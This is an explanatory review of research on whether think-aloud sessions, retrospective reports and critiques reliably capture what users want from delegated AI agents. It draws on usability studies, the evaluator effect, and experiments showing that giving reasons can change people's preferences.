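# How reliable are think-aloud and critique methods for finding out what users want from AI agents

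## What the methods are and what a reliable one would do

An AI agent is software that takes a goal in ordinary language and works toward it over many steps, searching websites, filling in forms or running other programs. It is a delegated agent when the person it works for does not take or approve the steps one by one. A delegated agent needs a specification, which is a description of what the person wants. The specification may be a written instruction, a list of criteria or a set of example choices. An elicitation method is any procedure for getting a specification from a person.

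Think-aloud and critique are two of the older elicitation methods. In a think-aloud study, people speak their thoughts while they work or describe them afterwards. In a critique, they say what is good or bad about a finished piece of work. Psychologists used think-aloud to study problem solving, and according to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), it informed the General Problem Solver, an early computer model of human reasoning. Software designers adopted it in the 1980s for usability testing, in which they watch people try to use a product. Researchers now apply it to agents.

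The reliability of these methods may matter a great deal. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write it up, concluded that the agents could not fully predict which actions users would choose, but could carry them out well once someone had specified them. If that holds more widely, the weak point is the specification, which raises the question of whether people's accounts of what they want are as reliable as developers assume.

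Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Boston to Lisbon. The agent books one for $410 with a fourteen-hour layover in Frankfurt, although one with a two-hour connection cost only $45 more. The agent has done what the traveller asked, but the traveller is furious. Real users run into a similar problem. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents and found that many who were planning a trip wanted to pick the flights themselves. Their criteria (frequent flyer miles, number of stops, time of day) depended on one another, and these users found them hard to write down as instructions.

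### Four kinds of session

In a strict concurrent think-aloud session, the experimenter asks the participant to concentrate on the task and to voice whatever thoughts come up, without describing or explaining them to anyone. People, especially students, still slip into explaining, so Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warm-up exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36 in the head while talking. A participant who does this correctly says fragments such as "carry the 2," "let's see," and "seven twenty." The participant then starts the real task, and the experimenter gives a neutral prompt if they go quiet. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, used "Please tell me what you are thinking" after a few seconds of silence, and needed it about once in fifty trials. Afterwards an analyst transcribes the recording and sorts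 the remarks into categories, which is so slow that for decades it limited samples to a handful of people.

Sessions with agents tend to be looser. Shome and colleagues held hour-long video calls in which each participant shared a screen and attempted two twenty-minute tasks. The interviewer occasionally asked what the participant thought was happening, what would come next, and how well the agent was doing. In such a session, our traveller might mutter "cheapest, obviously" while typing the request, read out a price or two, and perhaps say "fourteen hours?" if the itinerary is on screen and the traveller notices the right line. Otherwise, the transcript will contain nothing about layovers.

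In a retrospective report from memory, the person works in silence and recounts their thinking afterwards. Russo and colleagues collected these reports immediately after each problem. They showed some participants only their own answer and others only the original problem, and asked both groups what they had been thinking as they solved it. For the traveller, the equivalents are the booking confirmation and the original request. The traveller might say, "I was thinking about the price, and I assumed the times would be sensible." The first half sounds like memory. The second half may be memory too, or the traveller may have put it together after learning about Frankfurt, and an analyst can't tell which from the transcript.

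A recording can help people remember what they were thinking. Russo and colleagues tracked their participants' eye movements, replayed them over the problem, and asked people to explain why they had looked where they did. They concede that asking for explanations was a mistake, because it invites people to theorise about themselves. With an agent, the natural choice is to replay a screen recording or the agent's own log. Manus, one of the products that Shome and colleagues studied, has a dial for replaying its work. The interviewer plays the run, stops at each decision and asks what the user was thinking. The traveller sees the agent sort the results by price and click the top one, and says, "There, it should have looked at the duration."

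In a written critique, the person gets the output or the log of actions and writes down what is right or wrong with it, without trying to recall past thoughts. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking automated judges of agents, uses terms that are helpful here: a trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent and its environment did, a span is one step in it, a judgment records whether a step contains an error, and a critique is the text explaining the judgment. A language model writes the critiques in *Counsel*, but a user can work through a log in the same way. In a simpler version of the method, designers testing a booklet for the United States Postal Service gave readers green stickers to mark what they liked and red ones to mark what they disliked.

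The traveller's critique might read, "Never book a layover longer than four hours." Of the records so far, this comes closest to something an agent could act on. But the traveller may not have had a four-hour limit in mind until writing the critique.

### What people are able to report

Most users of these methods rely, knowingly or not, on the theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) that people can report what they are attending to. Whatever a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once, and people draw on its contents when they speak. New items push out old ones. Some of the contents pass into long-term memory, where a later question may or may not bring them back. Well-practised processes don't use short-term memory for their intermediate steps, so people can report only the result. For example, someone adding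 3 and 4 can report only the answer, while someone multiplying 17 by 45 can also report the partial products. By this account, an experienced flyer who rejects a bad itinerary at a glance may have very little to say about why.

Ericsson and Simon then sort verbal reports into three levels, according to how much work lies between the thought and the words.

| Level | What the speaker does | In the flight case | Predicted effect |
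|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says aloud thoughts that are already in words | Repeats "four hundred and ten" while comparing fares | None on the course of thought, and no slowing |
| 2 | Puts images and other non-verbal thoughts into words | Describes a mental picture of an airport at night | Some slowing and some gaps; the course of thought stays largely the same |
| 3 | Explains, gives reasons, or reports only a selected kind of thought | Says why a fare looks good | May change the course of thought, most of all if the speaker would not otherwise have attended to the information |

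Level 3 covers more than it seems to. Ericsson and Simon included an experiment in which drivers had to call out every traffic hazard they noticed, because a person who reports only one kind of thought must keep checking each thought against the request. "Tell me whenever the agent does something you don't like" is therefore a Level 3 instruction. Explaining a thought to a listener demands more, because the speaker has to spell it out, check whether it makes sense to the other person, and correct it. In their 1998 paper, Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people toward more orderly strategies because those are easier to communicate. Performance often improves, which is useful in teaching but a problem for measurement.

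Ericsson and Simon note that transcripts generally do not contain motives or reasons when the instructions do not ask for them. But a specification consists largely of reasons: criteria, limits and trade-offs. A session that only asks users to think aloud therefore supplies little of what an agent needs, and asking them for reasons is more likely to disturb their thinking.

Practitioners have mostly accepted the disturbance. *Usability Testing*, an essay on common practice, describes a "relaxed" form of thinking aloud that draws out users' reflections and proposals for redesign. In the script for *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the interviewer asks participants to talk through their decisions and warns them that they may be asked why they did something. Sauro, Atkins and Lewis report in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?* that people spoke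 for only about a third of the time in 27 recorded sessions. Half of that speech described actions and 27 percent explained decisions. They count the descriptions of actions as Level 2, which is generous because the 1980 definitions assign descriptions of one's own movements to Level 3 if the speaker was not already attending to them.

The form of a question also matters. If an interviewer asks the traveller whether the layover was a consideration, a yes is weak evidence, because the traveller could give that answer without consulting any memory. If the traveller brings up the layover unprompted, that is much stronger evidence that they thought about it. The theory has limits, since Russo and colleagues found that even correct instructions changed results on some tasks.

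### When the agent does the work

Ericsson and Simon based their account on people who were doing tasks themselves, such as sorting cards, proving theorems in logic and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In their model, people who think aloud are voicing thoughts that the task would have prompted anyway. Someone who has delegated a task to an agent does far less of that thinking, because the agent does work such as comparing fares.

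While the agent works, the user watches, waits or does something else. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design proposal, starts from people who hand over side tasks so that they can carry on with their main work. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) said that leaving the agent meant keeping track of two things at once, because it might finish, stall or ask for input at any moment. The waits can be brief. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, cites a median of about 45 seconds per turn for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users tend to let the agent run without approving each action but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

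If the 1980 account is right, a faithful think-aloud during the run will yield remarks about whatever the traveller is attending to, such as a progress indicator or an unrelated email. An interviewer who wants preferences has to ask for them, and the traveller then composes an evaluation on request, perhaps of steps they would otherwise have missed. Having to speak may also keep the traveller at the screen, in which case the session won't show a developer how closely people supervise an agent when left to themselves. Talking probably interferes less with watching an agent than with mental arithmetic, because a watcher has attention to spare. The more likely problem is that the session prompts opinions the traveller would not otherwise have formed.

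Replay also works differently when an agent did the work. A recording of a person's own work can remind them what they were thinking, but a recording of an agent's work may show steps the user never saw and so had no thoughts about at the time. A comment on such a step, such as "It should have looked at the duration", is a new judgment, and an analyst would do better to classify it as critique than as memory.

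The theory still fits the moments when the user acts, by wording the request, answering the agent's question, taking over the browser or deciding whether to accept the result. The traveller's thirty seconds of typing "cheapest" may provide more useful think-aloud data than the ten minutes of watching that follow.

### From a thought to a satisfied user

A developer who uses these methods depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. The user has a thought and reports it, someone turns the report into a specification, the agent acts on the specification, and the result either satisfies the user or doesn't.

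Reporting their thoughts aloud may change what people do, think or prefer, an effect called reactivity. A traveller who has to comment on every fare may begin to care about connection times and end up wanting a different flight. Russo and colleagues distinguish reactivity from mere slowing, which seldom affects a study's conclusions.

A report may also be low in veridicality, the degree to which it matches the thoughts or causes it describes. Someone can sincerely say "I always check the total travel time" and be wrong. People leave out some thoughts and describe others they never had. Russo and colleagues consider fabrication generally the more serious fault, because analysts treat an invented thought the same as a real one. They add that it is nearly impossible to test the veridicality of a concurrent report without a second, simultaneous source of data on the thinking.

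Next, somebody has to interpret what the user said. Friess (2011), in *Discourse Variations Between Usability Tests and Usability Reports*, studied that step in the Postal Service project by comparing what participants said in three sessions with what the designers who ran them later told their team. Only about a quarter of the issues participants raised reached the team. Of the 31 findings the designers presented, 45 percent misrepresented the session or had no basis in it. One participant said he really liked a chart, then called it confusing when he tried to use it; the team heard that he liked it. No designer presented a finding that contradicted an opinion they had voiced before the test. Three sessions run by fairly inexperienced testers cannot give a general error rate, but similar mistakes could happen elsewhere. An analyst who heard a traveller groan once about fourteen hours in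 Frankfurt might write "prefers nonstop flights," and the agent would then spend $300 that the traveller wanted to keep.

A sound specification can still produce the wrong behaviour if the agent ignores part of it or interprets "a reasonable layover" as nine hours. What users ask for also depends partly on what they think the agent can do. Some users in the *DRACULA* study avoided actions, such as adding code snippets, that they knew the system could not perform.

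Correct behaviour may not satisfy the user, either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can pass its developers' evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the task, often in ways that person has trouble noticing. Reported satisfaction also depends on when the user is asked. Users give an immediate rating before they learn how the agent's work turned out, and a hindsight rating afterwards. The traveller may be delighted with the $410 price on the day of booking and less satisfied when waiting in an airport overnight.

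Predictive validity covers the whole chain and is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome, here the user's choices or satisfaction. One could test it by writing a specification from the traveller's session, setting it aside, and then offering the traveller twenty pairs of itineraries to see how often the specification picks the same one they do. A second test would let the agent book a trip under that specification and ask the traveller for a rating afterward.

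A report can have predictive validity without veridicality, or the reverse. A traveller who makes up the four-hour limit on the spot has reported no earlier thought, yet the limit may predict every later choice. Another traveller truthfully reports that only the price came to mind, but an agent following the resulting specification books the flight through Frankfurt again. Developers ultimately need reports that predict what users will choose, and reactivity and poor veridicality matter as likely reasons why reports fail to do so.

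### Reliability and the evaluator effect

In everyday speech, a reliable method is one that people can trust. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a measurement that gives the same answer when repeated. Interviewing the traveller again next month should produce much the same specification, and so should having a second analyst work from the same recording. Validity is whether the answer is right. Ten analysts could read the transcript, all write "wants the lowest fare," and all be wrong about what the traveller wants. Low reliability still limits validity, because in classical test theory a measure's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.5 therefore caps the correlation at about 0.71.

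Usability researchers have studied agreement between analysts for decades and found it to be poor, a result they call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20 percent were found by all four evaluators, and 46 percent were found by only one.

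The usual measure, any-two agreement, divides the number of problems that both members of a pair reported by the number that at least one of them reported, and averages the result over all pairs:

agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one evaluator lists ten problems and another sixteen, with eight in common, their agreement is 8 / (10 + 16 − 8), or 44 percent. Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, *The evaluator effect* (2003), found average agreement between 5 and 65 percent across eleven studies of three methods, including think-aloud, for both novice and experienced evaluators. In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen gave recorded sessions to 19 experienced professionals, who each reported on average about a third of the problems their group found as a whole. Of the problems that several people reported, roughly a quarter to a third were rated "critical" by one professional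 and "minor" by another.

Sauro and colleagues tested whether evaluators agree more when they can hear users think aloud. Participants looked for a nonstop flight from Denver to Los Angeles on an airline's website. Agreement among four evaluators averaged 41 percent for think-aloud sessions and 34 percent for silent ones, a difference the researchers treat as weak evidence. Speech did help evaluators find more problems, with 38 distinct ones from 16 think-aloud sessions and 29 from 24 silent ones. But the evaluators still had to judge whether a remark revealed a problem. When one participant wondered aloud which flight he was choosing a seat for, only two of the four counted it as a problem.

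Some of this disagreement comes from vague instructions. Sauro and colleagues told their evaluators to note "issues and problems" and gave no other guidance. Friess asked two trained raters a much narrower question, whether a given item appeared in the session, in the designers' report or in both, and they agreed 85 percent of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, which allows for agreement by chance). Counting the problems also takes judgment. In the silent flight sessions, one evaluator merged 99 raw entries into 29 distinct problems, and someone else might have merged them differently.

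All of these people were listing faults in documents and interfaces, which are probably easier to identify than preferences, so agreement on specifications could well be lower. Studies of agents do not always measure agreement. Shome and colleagues, for example, settled their coding by discussion and consensus, which is accepted practice in qualitative research but gives no estimate of what a different pair of coders would have found. Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators. In the traveller example, two analysts would separately write specifications from the same recording, then check whether both specifications would lead to the same flight being booked.

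## Whether speaking aloud changes what people do and prefer

Even when two analysts agree about a recording, the session may have changed the user they are describing. Speaking aloud can affect how fast people work, how well they do and what they prefer. Usability researchers worry mainly about performance because they want to know where people will get stuck, and most of their experiments measure completion rates and clicks. Developers writing a specification for an agent have more reason to worry about preferences, because the agent may act for months on a preference that the session changed. Usability researchers have hardly studied whether speaking aloud changes preferences, and the best evidence comes from psychology experiments in which students were given jam and posters.

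### Speed and accuracy

The main evidence on performance is *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best of 94 studies that compared people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same task in silence. When experimenters asked people only to say the thoughts they were already having, speaking had a correlation of −.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from no effect, though those who spoke took longer.

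Asking people to explain themselves had a different result. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, break the review down into 47 studies of plain thinking aloud, with 1,995 participants, and 27 studies that also asked for explanations, with 875 participants. They report that speaking accounted for an average of 24 percent of the variation in performance in the second group. That would be a correlation of about .49, which is surprisingly large for a change of instructions, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, report that people who had to explain themselves did better. A traveller who has to justify every fare in a study may read baggage rules they would have skipped at home, and book a better flight as a result.

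Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the review that supports it, but other researchers have reached the same result for plain thinking aloud. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave 99 people ten trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second. ("First" comes to mind, but the answer is second.) If thinking aloud made people more reflective, those who did it should have fallen for fewer tricks. The researchers detected no difference, although with about fifty people in each group they could have missed a small one.

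Two decades before the meta-analysis, Russo and colleagues objected that the effect of thinking aloud depends on the task in ways Ericsson and Simon's theory does not predict. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: anagrams, mental addition of three three-digit numbers, visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, and choices between two gambles. Under the theory, thinking aloud should not have affected the anagrams or gambles, because people handle them in words and numbers. It could have affected addition, which fills short-term memory, and the matrices, because people have to turn pictures into words.

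Thinking aloud lowered accuracy on addition by 14 percentage points, as the theory would predict, but raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 points, which the theory would not predict. It made no reliable difference on the other two tasks. In a typical gamble, students chose between a 32 percent chance of $6.90 and a 54 percent chance of $4.30. The experimenters had told them to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which was the second ($2.32 against $2.21), so the result doesn't show whether thinking aloud changes preferences. Still, of the four tasks, this one is most like choosing a flight, where the traveller has to weigh one number against another.

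When Russo and colleagues compared talking with silence across all four tasks, they found no significant difference, because the gain on one task offset the loss on another. The meta-analysis's average of −.03 could also combine sizeable effects in opposite directions, so a developer studying one task needs to know the effect on that task. The individual figures in this experiment are fragile, however, since each comes from only six students solving 45 problems apiece. Russo and colleagues also suspected that researchers who found an effect of speaking tended to drop the project without publishing. They concluded that anyone who uses think-aloud should check it against a silent group instead of relying on the theory to predict which tasks speaking won't affect.

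Later exceptions are just as hard to predict. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by an average of 11 IQ points. It didn't raise younger adults' scores, and it had no effect on three other tasks. The experimenters suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no support for this when they tested it.

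Thinking aloud causes problems more consistently in tasks that people do without words. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a 2010 experiment by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty in which people who talked solved fewer spatial problems than people who kept quiet, but just as many verbal ones. Other experimenters found that people who tried to put their reasoning into words did worse on insight problems, whose solutions tend to arrive suddenly. Asking people for their thoughts instead of explanations may prevent this. Byrd and colleagues note that thinking aloud can even help with one puzzle of this sort, finding the word that goes with "apple", "family" and "house" ("tree").

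In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found a related effect, called verbal overshadowing, in which people who described a face in words became worse at recognising it afterwards. One explanation is that describing something shifts people towards verbal thinking and temporarily suppresses the kind they need to recognise faces. Defenders of think-aloud reply that these experiments asked people to describe every facial feature in as much detail as possible for five minutes, which a strict think-aloud session would never request. But a designer might well ask for something similar. If an agent produces six logos and the user has to describe each one, the user could find it harder to tell which of them they liked.

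### Talking while an agent interrupts

All the plain think-aloud studies in the 2011 review had people doing one task at a time, but someone who has delegated a task is often doing two. Hertzum and Holmegaard ran an experiment in which people handled two tasks, though without an agent. Thirty-two people tried to break four-digit codes, with up to eight guesses at each. In most rounds, a small matching task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds, announced by a sound, a white square on the screen, or both. Half of the participants thought aloud in the strict way.

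In Hertzum and Holmegaard's experiment, participants who thought aloud took 3.71 seconds to deal with an interruption, against 3.38 for those who did not. They may have been slower to notice it or slower to switch to it. When only a white square announced the interruptions, those thinking aloud solved 63 percent of the codes and the others 39 percent. Adding a sound removed this difference. Hertzum and Holmegaard discuss several explanations, but none fits all their data. They had expected time pressure to change the effect of thinking aloud, but it did not.

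A difference of a third of a second doesn't matter to a traveller answering an agent's question about seat selection. With sixteen people in each group and many measures, some of the odder results may also be chance. But the experiment does give developers a reason not to use think-aloud sessions to measure how quickly users notice that their agent needs input.

### Classic and relaxed sessions

Researchers call the strict kind of think-aloud session classic. In the relaxed kind, the moderator also asks for reasons and opinions. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared both kinds with silence while people used websites. Classic thinking aloud had little or no effect beyond making tasks longer. Relaxed sessions also made tasks longer, and people in them spent more of their time looking around in a general way, gave more commands to move within and between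 pages, and reported a heavier mental workload.

O'Brien and Wilson (2023), in *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, cite two other experiments with similar results. In one, relaxed sessions led more people to complete their tasks, and in the other, they led people to click more and view more pages. A developer watching such a session might conclude that travellers like to browse widely before booking a flight, when they browsed because someone kept asking them what they thought.

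Thinking aloud has some effect on how people rate an experience, even without a moderator. In *Does Thinking Aloud Affect Task Metrics?*, Sauro and Lewis combined ten online studies from 2022, in which 423 people each tried one task on a travel, property or restaurant website.

| Measure | Thinking aloud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 78% | 82% |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.5 |
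| Confidence of success (1–7) | 5.9 | 6.1 |

The differences in ease and confidence were statistically significant, and those who talked took about 20 percent longer. The ten studies did not all agree. In the first, people who talked found it easier to book a flight on United's website than silent people did, but when Sauro and Lewis repeated the study twice with the same task and participant pool, the talkers found it harder both times. The people who stay in such a study may also be unusual. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports four online studies in which half of the participants dropped out when asked to think aloud, compared with 19 percent of those who only had to share their screens. Immediate ratings of an agent collected during a think-aloud session will probably be slightly low.

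Despite all this, relaxed sessions are popular. O'Brien and Wilson cite a survey of 207 practitioners in which about 70 percent said they intervened at least some of the time, and an observational study in which moderators spoke one word for every five to seven from the user. Practitioners intervene because classic sessions yield so little. People mostly describe what they are doing and read text off the screen, and an evaluator can see both on the recording. Hertzum, Borlund and Kristoffersen (2015), in *What Do Thinking-Aloud Participants Say?*, cite a comparison in which evaluators found 88 usability problems from relaxed sessions, 40 of them from the users' words alone, and 55 from classic sessions, 12 of them from words alone. But in another comparison that O'Brien and Wilson cite, relaxed sessions turned up more problems, but mostly minor ones, and in a third the two kinds of session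 turned up about the same number.

O'Brien and Wilson interviewed nine practitioners in Britain who use the relaxed method. One of them said, "You just won't get data unless you interrupt." The practitioners knew that their questions changed what people did, and took steps to limit this. But they did not think it was realistic to aim for a faithful record of natural behaviour, and some thought of the session as a kind of interview. O'Brien and Wilson defend the practitioners, arguing that what users say can be valid and useful even if their behaviour is not wholly realistic.

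This defence is reasonable for someone redesigning a website. If a question leads a user to complain about a confusing button, the designer can look at the button and test a new one on other people. A specification is harder to check because it is supposed to describe the user's own preference. If the question changed that preference, the developer has no separate object to inspect.

### How giving reasons changes preferences

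Some people report that thinking aloud changes their judgments, even when the moderator only asks them to keep talking. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked 44 people to spend half an hour online learning how gut bacteria affect health. The moderator told them to narrate their stream of consciousness and prompted them only to keep talking. When asked afterwards how this had affected them, ten said that it felt unnatural, eight that it divided their attention and seven that it slowed them down. Five said it had made them more deliberate, including one who wrote that talking "made me second guess why I was doing it that way." Another said it had made them choose a path and stick to it. These are people's own impressions, with no silent group for comparison, so they may be wrong about the cause, but their answers suggest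 that even neutral prompts can disturb users.

Experiments that ask people for their reasons give more direct evidence. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated several brands of strawberry jam. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The students who wrote reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated the jams.

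In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices moved away from expert opinion, defined as the ratings of students who had evaluated the courses. The students who rated attributes also distinguished less sharply between courses. This should interest developers because rating every attribute is close to what users do when they fill in a list of criteria for an agent.

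One can fairly ask why students should agree with experts about jam, since someone who likes a runny jam has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and designed a new experiment that used students' own later satisfaction as the standard.

They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, two of which featured cats. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after being told that nobody would collect their answers. The control group wrote about their choice of degree and their career plans. All of the students then rated the posters from 1 to 9. After announcing that the study was over, the experimenter offered each student a poster to take home and left the room while the student chose.

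| Poster | Average rating, control | Average rating, gave reasons | Chosen by, control | Chosen by, gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

In the control group, 20 of 21 students took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. An average of 25 days later, a caller reached 40 of the students by phone and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied by roughly half a standard deviation, although on the day they took their posters home, they had rated them at least as highly as the control students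 had rated theirs.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to some reasons being easier to put into words than others. People often can't tell exactly why they like a picture, so they mention whatever comes to mind and sounds plausible. The students found about twice as many good things as bad things to say about the humorous posters, while for the paintings the two were closer to even. They then adopted the opinion that their reasons implied. When an assistant scored how favourable each student's reasons were, the scores had an average correlation of .93 with the student's own ratings. A few weeks later, students who had taken home a humorous poster had forgotten their reasons and gone back to judging pictures in their usual way.

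One result fits this explanation less well. If giving reasons lowered satisfaction only by leading students to the wrong poster, those who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been as satisfied as control students who took one. They scored −.10 on the satisfaction measure, against .23 for the control students. The comparison is weak because it covers only 33 students, who sorted themselves by what they chose. Still, analysing a choice might take some of the pleasure out of it even when the choice stays the same.

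It is hard to know how far to trust these findings, because the poster experiment was small and much of the supporting work that Wilson and colleagues cite comes from Wilson's own group. In that work, students who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as those who did so once, so the effect does not seem to wear off with practice. A direct replication by an independent laboratory, with several hundred people and the follow-up call, would be more useful than further argument about the mechanism.

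The idea that people choose better when they don't think is a separate claim, and it has held up poorly. In the experiments in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, people who were distracted before a complicated choice did no better than people who thought about it. Wilson and colleagues claim only that asking for reasons can temporarily change a preference, and that the person may later regret the change. They acknowledge that a changed opinion may sometimes be better informed.

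### Asking why a user dislikes an agent's step

Suppose the traveller's agent shortlists a hotel that the traveller doesn't like the look of, and the interviewer asks why. The real reason may be that the photographs look gloomy, but that is hard to put into words, and the map shows that the hotel is a twenty-minute walk from the station. The traveller says "It's too far out" and begins to judge the other hotels by distance. The analyst writes "within five minutes of the station," and the agent books a bright orange business hotel beside the tracks. By the time of the stay, the traveller has forgotten about distance and is unhappy with the hotel.

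The risk depends on the task. Wilson and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would be misled by explaining why they like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and most of them are the real ones. Flights are fairly similar, since price, duration and number of stops account for most of what people care about. Hotels, room designs and the tone of an email are more like posters. So a developer probably takes less risk in asking why a user rejected a flight than in asking why they disliked a paragraph the agent wrote.

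Experience may also reduce the effect of giving reasons. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons ended up much less satisfied than the control group (−.54 against .21), while among those who had taken more, the gap was small (−.02 against .14). The statistical support for that difference is mixed, but in an earlier study, giving reasons likewise changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot. If the same holds for AI agents, giving reasons will most change what users say they want on the tasks they understand least, which may be the ones they most want to delegate.

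Practitioners disagree about asking "why". O'Brien and Wilson note that some guides recommend it and that another advises moderators to avoid it because it can sound like a judgment. The preference experiments give a better reason for caution, which is that explaining an attitude can change it. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people who focus on how they feel about something, without trying to explain it, do not shift their attitudes in the same way. An interviewer could therefore ask how the traveller feels about the hotel, or which of two hotels they would rather stay in, and ask for reasons only after recording the choices.

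Asking people for a number instead of a reason may still affect what they do. In experiments by Double and Birney, people rated their confidence after each reasoning puzzle. The ratings improved the scores of people who were already sure of their abilities and lowered the scores of people who weren't. The same thing happened when the ratings concerned something irrelevant, such as whether two squares were the same colour, but not when the experimenters left out the word "confident". These experiments tested puzzle solving rather than preferences, and other studies of confidence ratings have found no effect. But interviewers in agent studies ask users how well the agent is doing, and a user who has just thought about whether they trust it may watch the next step differently.

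The timing of any test matters even more than the wording. If a developer asks a user for reasons, writes the specification, and checks it within the hour by offering the user some pairs of hotels, the poster experiment suggests that the specification would pass. The students' reasons agreed closely with the ratings they gave minutes later, and predicted fairly well which poster they took home, because all of these came from the same temporary state of mind. Wilson and colleagues report that the attitudes people express after analysing their reasons poorly predict what they do once they have had a chance to look again. The agent will act in that later period, when the user is no longer explaining their choices. A fairer test would wait a few weeks before offering the pairs, and would include users who never had to give a reason.

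## Whether people can report why they chose

Users may be wrong about the reasons for their preferences even when an interview doesn't change those preferences. Suppose the traveller picks a $455 flight with a two-hour connection and says they chose it for the short connection. If they actually chose it because the fare was marked "recommended", their report leaves out a real influence and includes a false one. Both errors lower veridicality, but they affect a specification differently. Leaving out a real influence deprives the agent of a criterion it needs, while including a false one may lead it to spend users' money on something they don't care about.

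People can report every thought they had while choosing and still be wrong about why they chose. A traveller who says "I chose this flight because of the connection" implies that they would have chosen differently if the connection had been longer. They may well remember thinking about the connection, but they have never seen what they would have done with a different list of flights. A researcher can test how the list affects choices by showing the same fares to two random groups, with the "recommended" label on a different flight for each.

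### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

The best-known case against trusting people's reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed psychology experiments and argued roughly as follows:

1. Experimenters can establish that something influenced people's behaviour by varying it and comparing groups.
2. When experimenters ask those people what influenced them, they often fail to mention it, and many deny it when asked directly.
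3. They answer readily all the same. Someone asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name can only say that it came to them, but someone asked why they like a friend has plenty to say. If people aren't observing their own thinking, these answers must come from somewhere else.
4. The likely source is a general theory about what causes what. People name whatever seems a plausible cause of the response, much as an outsider would.

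Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people explain their choices using theories about what plausibly caused them, and that these explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case. People should therefore be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. The Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion* overstates this conclusion by summarising it as a claim that reports on mental processes are confabulated.

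One of their examples is an experiment Nisbett ran with Stanley Schachter in 1966. Participants took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill and been told it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are the usual symptoms of being shocked. The experimenters expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so put up with stronger shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks.

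An interviewer then told each participant in the pill group that they had taken more shock than average, and asked why. A typical answer was that the participant had built radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to electric shock. When asked whether they had thought about the pill, participants tended to say they had been too worried about the shock. Only 3 of the 12 reported blaming the pill for their symptoms. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, the others typically found it interesting and said many people probably would think that way, but that they hadn't.

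The experiment doesn't prove that people blamed the pill, since nobody could observe whether they did. Nisbett and Wilson reply that their argument doesn't depend on this. Whatever the mechanism, what the interviewer told people about the pill changed how much shock they took, and most of them left it out of their explanations.

A much older experiment shows people misidentifying what led them to a solution. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also gave some people an earlier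 hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help anyone. Everyone who saw both hints credited the useless one and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

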